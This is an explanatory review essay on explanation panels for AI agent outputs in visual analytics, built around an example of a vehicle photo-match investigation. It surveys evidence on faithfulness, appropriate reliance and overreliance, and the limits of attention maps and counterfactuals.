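# Explanation panels for AI agent outputs in visual analytics: what helps experts verify or challenge a result, and where attention maps and counterfactuals fall short

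## What is an explanation panel, and what should it let an expert do?

An explanation panel sits beside an AI system's output in an analysis interface and shows why the system produced that output and with what confidence. Such panels belong to visual analytics, which combines automated analysis with interactive visualisation so that people can understand very large and complex data and make decisions based on it. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the computer scientist Daniel Keim and colleagues. An example of visual analytics is an analyst drawing a box around some points on a map and seeing every linked chart redraw for those points.

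The computation used to come from methods that each did one job, such as a clustering algorithm or a classifier for a single kind of image. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, now do much of that work. A large multimodal model is a foundation model that takes images or other media as well as text. The most common kind is the vision-language model, which can answer a written question about a photograph. An AI agent is a system, built on a foundation model, that plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. It may write and run code, search a database or call a specialised image matcher before it returns a result.

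### When the agent selects the steps

*Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) divides a visual analytics system into an algorithm layer (the analytical methods), a control layer (the parameters and the order of steps) and a view layer (the displays). Designers used to set all three before an expert opened the program. An agent can now assemble the steps while the expert waits and write a missing method itself, but agents are not yet as good at controlling linked, interactive displays.

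An expert who has used a fixed tool for years knows where it fails, but an agent may answer her question with a sequence of steps that nobody has run before. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that this sequence takes shape only during execution, as intermediate results redirect the plan. In *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the analyst as now overseeing the analysis, rather than driving it step by step. This change is recent. Stähle and colleagues reviewed 90 systems from a July 2025 literature search, and the software agents in them still had little autonomy. Much of what the field knows about experts and their tools therefore comes from software that did little unprompted.

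Lee and colleagues list new ways an analysis can go wrong: the agent may misread the question, pick a method that does not suit the data, or draw a misleading chart. They worry that the screen can still look correct when this happens. Keeping a record of every step helps an expert find such faults, but Lee and colleagues add that a traceable analysis can still be wrong.

An explanation panel appears beside an AI agent's result and helps an expert decide whether to accept it. Suppose an investigator wants to trace a vehicle through 4,000 photographs from phones, traffic cameras and social media. These make about eight million pairs, too many to compare by eye, so she gives the job to an agent. It reports with 92% confidence that the truck in photograph A reappears in photograph B. If she accepts a false match, she places somebody's truck on a road where it never was, and if she rejects a true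 one, she loses a lead.

### The framework of Worring and colleagues

Worring, Zahálka and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era*, set out a design for this kind of work in a paper whose current version dates from June 2026. Among the applications they discuss are police investigations and the study of images from incidents like MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Their interface has four parts:

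- *Outputs* holds the results and the ways of displaying them: here, the two photographs and the claimed match.
- *Process* lets the user navigate the collection and shows how far the agents have got. Agents work asynchronously, so some may still be searching while she reads.
- *Knowledge* holds what the analysis has established so far. It marks whether a person or the AI supplied each item, and whether the item came from an explicit source or from patterns in the model's parameters.
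- *Trust* holds the rationale for a result (the reasons stated in words), measures of confidence, and depictions of how well the system performs.

An explanation panel corresponds most closely to the trust part, though it borrows from knowledge whenever the user asks where something came from.

Worring and colleagues place agents that specialise in analysis, search, query or generation behind the interface, with a coordinator agent above them. A "guidance and trust loop" connects these agents to the user. She specifies a query, and an agent returns a structured result. The interface shows the result alongside the agent's chain of thought, uncertainty and performance, so that she can spot problems or verify the output before acting on it. Her feedback goes through the coordinator to the responsible agent, and the loop starts again.

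For the trust part, Worring and colleagues propose attention visualisation, counterfactual explanations, and splitting a task into steps that a person can oversee. An attention map shows the weights that a model's attention layers give to each part of the input. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. Worring and colleagues concede that explaining foundation models is hard, yet they state as fact that attention visualisation shows which parts of an image, video or text influenced the output. They report no test of either technique, on a model or with people. They developed the framework through nearly a hundred person-hours of discussion among themselves, and they call the evaluation of human-AI teaming an open challenge. The framework gives a reasonable account of where an explanation should sit on the screen and when the user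 needs it, but experiments would have to show whether attention maps and counterfactuals belong there.

The framework makes this harder by treating all the models and tools behind an agent as "one virtual model" that returns an output with a rationale. This lets engineers swap components freely, but in the investigator's case a specialised vehicle matcher may have compared the trucks, while a language model only wrote the sentence on her screen. An attention map of the language model would then concern only the wording of the message, not how the trucks were matched.

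### Verifying, understanding, contesting

An explanation can serve several needs. The investigator may want to verify that this is the same truck, understand why the agent answered as it did, or contest the match and have it corrected or struck out. A panel that serves one of these needs well can be useless for the others.

An expert can verify a result without involving the model. She can open both photographs at full size and compare number plates, dents, times and places. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) use "verify" for activities intended to assess an agent's steps or results, which do not necessarily establish that a result is correct. They watched ten spatial biologists, who study how cells are arranged in tissue, direct Claude Science, an agent made by Anthropic, on their own images. All ten said afterwards that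 a full explanation plus the code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see. This is a stated preference from a small group recruited largely through existing collaborations, but it matched their behaviour, as all of them consulted the images.

Inspecting the agent's work did not always lead experts to the right conclusion. One participant suspected an error in the agent's background subtraction, compared the output with the raw image in a separate viewer, and found the agent's work good. Another saw that the agent had flagged some unusually large cells but dismissed the warning, relying on their own knowledge to attribute the size to the tissue. The large cells actually resulted from the agent's choice of a segmentation method (a way of drawing cell boundaries) that did not suit that tissue.

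Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, distinguish understanding a model from verifying it, which asks only whether it works. They cite an image classifier, studied by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, that recognised horses correctly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. The truck match could be right in the same way. If the model matched the two photographs because both bear the watermark of one news agency, a check of this pair would pass, and the investigator would not learn that other matches based on the watermark are unreliable. An accurate explanation can also help her catch a wrong match. If it shows that the model relied on the company logo on the door, and she knows that the company owns forty such trucks, she can see that the logo is not enough to identify this one.

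An expert can contest a result only if the system can change in response. Biecek and Samek describe interfaces in which users ask "why not?" or supply a counterexample, and the system responds with a revised explanation or output. Lee and colleagues want consequential decisions to be reversible, with a system that traces the downstream effects and leaves unaffected work alone. For example, if the match between A and B has already been added to a timeline, removing the match should also remove the route that depended on it.

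Worring and colleagues describe "tunnel vision", in which foundation models tend to hold on to a single strategy and then drop it entirely at the slightest scepticism from the user. If an agent withdraws the match as soon as the investigator expresses doubt, it gives her no evidence that the doubt was justified, because it might have withdrawn a correct match just as fast.

### Faithfulness and plausibility, trust and reliance

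Suppose the panel outlines a dent in the driver's door in both photographs. The outline is persuasive because a human examiner would point to the same dent, but the dent may not have affected the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the standard terms for this distinction. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

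If the match was actually based on the street behind the truck, outlining the dent is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on the explanation. An outline around a watermark would look absurd, but if it were faithful, it would be the most useful thing on the screen, because she would know to discount the match.

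Common ways of scoring explanations do not separate plausibility from faithfulness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those that people drew, or by asking people. Neither method tests the model itself, so neither can measure faithfulness. The problem is worse for explanations in words. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible self-explanations, and it treats how to evaluate their faithfulness as an open problem.

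*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and that both faithfulness and the check's result are matters of degree. In the truck example, an expert could paint the dent out of the image and rerun the comparison. If the truck still matches, the dent was not necessary for the match, though it may have contributed along with other features.

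A second pair of terms, trust and reliance, describes the person using the output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows the psychologists John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the output. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their own first estimate towards the machine's.

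*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the example of someone who places high trust in a system because it agrees with her, without having assessed its advice. The goal for a panel is therefore *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct output, from overreliance, which is failing to correct a wrong one. An investigator who accepts every match never under-relies, but she over-relies whenever the agent is wrong. A panel that only increases her trust pushes her toward accepting everything. In an experiment cited by Hugie and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of AI recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct.

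### Which explanations need the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. People who run the model on their own computers can read the weights and the activations that each input produces at every layer. Those who use an API (application programming interface) send inputs from their program to another company's server and get outputs back, sometimes with probabilities for the words in them.

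An attention map requires this inside access, and so does a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as correctness from the model's activations. Without the weights, a panel can still:

- display the model's stated rationale and stated confidence;
- ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer recurs;
- change the photograph, run the model again and see whether the answer changes;
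- ask the model what change would have altered its answer, though the reply is then only the model's own claim.

Biecek and Samek make the same distinction in their scale for testing models. A tester with limited access can only query the model and look for weak points, while a tester with full access can follow decision paths and compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

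Methods that explain a model from the outside are well established. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, categorised 542 papers on visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in AI. He counted 395 that treat the model as a black box and 165 that use its internals, with some in both groups; 196 had no evaluation. Most of these techniques were developed for classifiers, which answer in a fraction of a second and can be queried thousands of times. That many queries is impractical for an agent that takes minutes per run. If the agent relies on a model accessed through an API, the provider can also update that model. Lou and colleagues warn that the "same" agent may not behave the same way from one session to the next, so a rerun made next month to explain today's match might test a different system.

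The investigator's employer may have little choice of model. Worring and colleagues observe that many of the large models are available only through the cloud, which rules them out for many organisations, including government bodies. A smaller model run locally can have its internals inspected, but they expect it to leave more of the analysis to the expert. Access to the internals also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. An attention map drawn from the true weights can still mislead the expert about what determined the answer. Rerunning the model with one region painted out shows how it behaves without that region, and this doesn't require access to the weights.

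### What the investigator could ask of the panel

With the truck match in front of her, she could put these requests to the panel:

- *Show both trucks at full resolution, with the time, place and source of each photograph.* This is plain verification, and no access to the model can replace it.
- *What speaks against the match?* She needs the features that differ as well as those that agree, and the other trucks in the collection that came close.
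- *Which parts of the photographs did the answer rest on?* An attention map is one candidate for an answer, painting out regions and rerunning is another, and they may disagree.
- *What would have changed the answer?* For instance, would the match survive if the logo were missing from photograph B?
- *Do the model's activations carry signs that this answer is wrong?* Only a panel with inside access can try to answer.
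- *92% of what?* The figure might be a similarity score, a number the language model wrote, or a measured rate at which matches like this one prove right. Only the last would tell her how many of a hundred such matches to expect to be wrong.
- *Which tool compared the trucks, on which files, and did the agent do what it had planned?* Some systems keep the record this requires: *HiLSVA* (2026), an agent system for scientific visualisation, stores both the planned and the executed steps.
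- *The dent is older than photograph A and is missing from photograph B. Look again.* Here she is contesting. The agent should re-examine the pair with her evidence in hand, report what changed and why, and correct whatever it had already built on the match.

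## Do explanations help experts tell right outputs from wrong ones?

In some experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers. In others they changed little, and in a few they improved people's decisions. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things, and partly because only some explanations gave people a practical way to check the answer.

### How researchers measure reliance

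Suppose the investigator's agent judges 100 pairs of photographs, answering "same truck" or "different trucks", and is right about 80 of them. She accepts or rejects each answer, first without an explanation panel and then, on a comparable set of pairs, with one. These invented numbers show what can happen:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
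| Right answers she rejects (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong answers she rejects (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct final judgements (of 100) | 80 | 81 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting one means choosing the other. Her correct judgements are therefore the right answers she accepts plus the wrong answers she rejects: 72 + 8 = 80 without the panel, and 78 + 3 = 81 with it. Judged by accuracy alone, the panel helps slightly, but with it she catches only 3 of the agent's 20 errors, down from 8. Her overreliance rises from 60% to 85% of the wrong answers, while her under-reliance falls from 10% to 2.5% of the right ones.

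One useful measure is the gap between how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones. The gap is 30 points without the panel (90% minus 60%) and 12.5 points with it (97.5% minus 85%). With the panel, she agrees with the agent more often, but her agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right.

Whether she should want this panel depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm from her mistakes is 12*k* + 8 without the panel and 17*k* + 2 with it. The panel is better only if *k* is below 1.2. An investigator who could wrongly place somebody's truck at a crime scene would probably set *k* much higher.

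Whether the panel helps also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose she moves to blurred night-time photographs, where the agent is right on only 70 pairs in 100, and keeps accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Her accuracy would now be 75% without the panel and about 73% with it, so the same change in her behaviour that seemed to help slightly on the easier photographs would make her less accurate on these.

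Many tasks have more than two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still replace it with another wrong one. Researchers therefore often report the accuracy of people's final answers separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. This requires an experiment that includes wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, a limitation it acknowledges, so an explanation that made clinicians accept everything would have scored perfectly.

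Another useful study design keeps the AI's advice but replaces the explanation with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for ten cases, without telling the clinicians, by shuffling which patient features went with which contributions to the recommended dose. If clinicians decide equally well with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanation isn't helping them.

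Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these counts, because people who report more trust might accept more right answers, more wrong answers or both. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher trust. In one of them, about 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Trust may also grow when an explanation matches what the person already thinks. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted a diagnosis slightly more when the AI named the same features of the lesion as they had (correlation 0.087).

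If the investigator accepts a match on strong evidence and it later proves false, judging by the outcome alone would count her decision as overreliance, even though she may have decided sensibly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the accepted answer was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person had a good policy for when to accept. The experiments below mostly measure outcome-graded reliance, because researchers can observe outcomes directly.

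### Lay participants and an AI of equal skill

By 2020 a number of studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight examples, and in all of them the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their score, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes.

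Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, and kept around 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

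One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups saw both of these plus an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answer, drawing on a test preparation book. Some participants saw an explanation for only the AI's top answer, and others also saw one for its second choice.

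People working alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words left them at 88%, a difference easily explained by chance. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the book reviews or the logic questions either. Highlights chosen by a person did not do significantly better than those computed from the model, so poor explanation quality is unlikely to be the whole problem.

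Bansal and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the invented case above when they analyzed right and wrong advice separately. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation when the AI was wrong did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on this task were obvious to them. Participants could learn this because they found out after every answer whether they had been right. An investigator may wait months to find out whether a match was correct, or may never find out.

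### Clinicians and explanations of images

Results from crowd workers reading beer reviews may not apply well to specialists reading scans. The most direct test with clinicians is a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians saw the AI's rating with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray the model had used most.

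Without the AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Jabbour and colleagues also used deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. With biased models, accuracy fell below the 73% baseline by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

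The heatmaps may have helped by a couple of points, but the 95% confidence interval for their effect is wide, from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They certainly did not undo the damage, which is surprising because they exposed the fault. On one patient's X-ray, the heatmap for the model that rated pneumonia by age highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the rating. In Jabbour's view, the problem is that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

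Another experiment, run between April and September 2022, compared two ways of explaining advice about chest X-rays. Each of the 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas of the X-ray. Others saw a typical example of the proposed disease beside their patient's image. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to well-made explanations, not whether a real model can produce them.

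When the advice was right, physicians with boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for physicians with example images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, but there were too few wrong cases for this difference to be meaningful. Because three quarters of the advice was right, physicians with boxes were about five points more accurate on average, but there was no sign that the boxes helped anyone spot an error. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, even though they could open the full X-ray at any time to check it. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study did not test whether either kind was better than none.

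Some results with specialists are more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of diseased and healthy images identified correctly, was 79.1% in the group with an unexplained AI and 83.8% in the group whose AI explained its output. Both groups identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy ones. The averages imply that radiologists judged about 77% of healthy images correctly with explanations and about 68% without.

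In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a map of the image areas that most affected the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review that describes this study, rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including this one. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but a survey cannot establish whether heatmaps changed their decisions.

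In all these experiments, people accepted or corrected a diagnosis or a label. An agent in visual analytics may return a chart, a route or a ranking after dozens of steps, and the expert may have to judge the steps as well as the result. The evidence from X-rays applies most directly to individual judgements within such an analysis, such as the truck match.

### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well a person alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

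People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into deciding how to divide a task between the person and the AI.

Their result is a good reason to doubt that adding any explanation to any system improves performance. It is weaker evidence about appropriate reliance, because most of the experiments measured overall performance, which can hide changes in reliance. In the invented truck case, overall accuracy barely changed while the number of errors caught fell by more than half. The analysis also grouped all kinds of explanation together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that an explanation's effect depends on factors such as the type of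 AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers to study generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and found the same overall pattern. People with generative AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002).

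That seems to reverse the 2024 finding, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory. They compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and they did not correct for testing many possible factors. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions it reviewed.

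A bigger difficulty for panel designers is that the 2026 result is a comparison with people working alone. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that makes the person accept every answer will increase the gain over working alone. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in studies from before 2020. The 2026 result could therefore mean that explanations help people judge AI outputs, or that they make people defer to a stronger system. Experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice could show which.

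### Are experts better at this than lay people?

The two meta-analyses also differ on expertise. Participant type had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants. The 2026 finding is exploratory, like the one about explanations, and it concerns overall gains, not the ability to catch errors.

A person's skill relative to the AI seems to matter more than whether she counts as an expert. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

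Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same pool of crowd workers did different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, without needing to be bird experts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

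So the same person can be an expert in one part of an analysis and a lay person in another. The investigator may be much better than the agent at comparing dents but much worse at judging whether its matching software suits low-light images. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were misled despite being professionals, although many did not specialize in reading X-rays.

In the experiment with 220 physicians, radiologists were better than other doctors at distinguishing useful from useless advice when they rated it, because their ratings dropped more when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the boxes around suspicious areas helped radiologists if the AI's reported confidence was low, and helped the other physicians if it was high. A panel tested on one group may therefore work differently for another.

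Experts can also use their knowledge to justify dismissing a correct warning, as the spatial biologist did when attributing the unusually large cells to the tissue.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong answers are often making a choice about effort, which would explain many of these results. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer.

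In one experiment, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. To check this explanation, participants had to estimate the calories in every ingredient themselves, which is no easier than estimating the total for the meal, so we should not expect the explanation to reduce overreliance on the AI.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance, as the investigator sees it, that the agent's answer is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worth her while when

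*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the analyst thinks one answer in five is wrong (*p* = 0.2), a check would reveal nine errors in ten (*q* = 0.9), and a false match wastes an hour of her time (*L* = 60 minutes). A check is then worth up to *pqL* = 10.8 minutes. An explanation can help by making the check quicker (lower *c*) or more conclusive (higher *q*). It can also do harm if it is fluent enough to convince her that only one answer in twenty is wrong. A check is then worth just 2.7 minutes to her, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. That would produce the pattern Bansal and colleagues observed on beer reviews and logic questions.

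Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. This is good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and reward. But an AI's answer is unusually easy to check in a maze, since anyone can follow the proposed route and see whether it hits a wall.

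Fok, who also worked on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. Describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. He adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any method of explanation, which would limit what even an excellent panel could achieve. In terms of the inequality, *q* is low for most tasks and better explanations cannot raise it much.

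This fits several of the results. A highlighted phrase in a beer review doesn't show whether the review turns negative at the end, so a careful participant still has to read it all. A map of a brain scan shows where the model found its evidence, but the neurosurgeon still has to make the diagnosis. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried several kinds of explanation for an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. With one kind, they could check individual lesions and caught local errors, but not faults in how the AI combined the lesions into a stage. They trusted another kind most because it resembled their own clinical reasoning.

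The same reasoning would explain why the radiologists raised fewer false alarms on healthy images but detected lesions at the same rate, although the experiment was not designed to test this. If an explanation marks the spot where the AI suspects a lesion, a radiologist can check that spot and see that nothing is there. If the AI has missed a lesion, there is no mark, and she has to search the whole image as before.

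Jabbour's heatmaps are harder to explain. Noticing that a heatmap covers the bones and not the lungs takes a few seconds, so if people catch errors whenever checking takes little effort, clinicians should have noticed and corrected this one. Fok's version of the account fits this result better. The heatmap could reveal that the model had a bad reason for its rating, but the patient might still have had pneumonia, and the clinician had to make the diagnosis from the beginning to find out. The boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians are a problem for both versions. They marked a particular place to inspect, yet there is no evidence that physicians with boxes did better than physicians with example images when the advice was wrong. Physicians seem to have used the time they saved to move on. Making a check easy does not ensure that anyone performs it, and designers may need other measures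 to get people to stop and look.

Some of the agent's answers are far easier for the investigator to check than others. If it reports that the truck in photograph A reappears in photograph B, she has one pair to examine out of eight million, and a panel that shows the two number plates side by side at full size can let her do that in seconds. If it reports that the truck appears in no other photograph, the panel has no pair to show, so she would have to look through the other 3,999 photographs or test the agent on some in which she already knows the truck appears.

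## Does an attention map show what the answer rests on?

An attention map, which colours a photograph by the model's attention weights, could speed up the investigator's check by showing her where to look. If the driver's door is bright red in both photographs, she will probably conclude that the model matched the trucks by their doors. Whether she is right depends on what the weights measure.

### How a model computes attention

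Most vision-language models turn the picture and the question into a single sequence of *tokens*, which are patches of the picture or pieces of text. As Dong and Crisan (2025) explain in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, for example 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. An adaptor converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the words.

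Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer computes three vectors from every token. The *query* determines which other tokens this one draws on, the *key* determines how strongly others draw on it, and the *value* is what it passes to them. When the model is about to write its answer, the last token in the sequence collects information in four steps:

1. The layer multiplies this token's query with the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the results. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the key vectors, gives each token a score.
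2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products.
4. It adds this sum to the vector that the last token already held, and further calculations transform the result before the next layer begins.

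Suppose only three tokens matter, all of them patches of photograph B, and their scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. An attention map displays these weights. What reaches the answer also depends on the values, which here have sizes 0.1, 2 and 1:

| Patch | Weight (shown on the map) | Size of value | Contribution |
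|---|---|---|---|
| Street behind the truck | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Driver's door | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Front wheel | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The street is by far the brightest patch on the map, but it contributes the least, less than a fifth as much as the door. The last column is also a simplification, because values are vectors, and two that point in opposite directions cancel out. Later layers can also amplify a contribution or make no use of it.

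### From a thousand maps to one picture

A layer runs many of these calculations side by side. Each one is a *head*, with its own queries, keys and values. The main model that researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) and Edge Hill University used in *AnswerMap* (2026) has 36 layers. If each layer had 32 heads, the model would produce 1,152 attention maps for a single word of its answer. To put one picture on the screen, a designer has to choose among them or combine them:

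- *Combine everything.* Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) do this in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They pool the attention of all heads and layers to show which parts of a chart a model attended to for each word of its answer.
- *Pick one layer*, such as the last, or the one whose maps best matched known objects in a trial.
- *Follow the weights through the layers.* If the answer token gives weight 0.5 to some token, and that token gave weight 0.4 to a patch one layer earlier, this route counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Attention rollout adds up all such routes.
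- *Weight by influence.* Dong and Crisan multiply each attention weight by its gradient, so that weights to which the output is more sensitive count for more. They do this because attention alone doesn't reveal how much each part of the input influenced the response.

These choices can produce different maps for the same answer. Dong and Crisan applied their method to models that answer questions about charts, and concluded that no single image always captures how a model reached its response. They admit that reading the maps "can be more of an art than a science".

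Averaging may also blur the maps from the heads that matter most. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) describes models that draw a box around an object named in a question. The 20 heads most involved in locating the object produced maps centred on it. When the researchers disabled those heads, attention on the object largely disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place. This is good evidence that some heads help to find the object. In these examples, the average over all heads also fell on the object, so averaging does not always hide it.

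Visual analytics researchers have built tools for examining the separate maps. *Foundation Models Meet Visualizations*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), describes one by Li and colleagues (2023) for vision transformers, which are image models built from attention layers. The tool presents attention from several angles, including how important each head is. That suits a developer who has a few hours to diagnose a model, but an investigator with a queue of matches needs one picture that she can trust.

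A patch's token starts out describing only that patch, but every layer mixes in information from other tokens. By the later layers, the vector at the door's position may contain information about the street or the whole scene. A bright door therefore shows the investigator which position the model drew on, but she still has to guess what information was there. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution method built around this problem.

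### The debate about text models

Researchers first argued about attention as explanation for models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. If the weights can change that much without affecting the answer, it is hard to argue that the answer rested on them. The same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that attention weights are only a noisy predictor of an input's importance.

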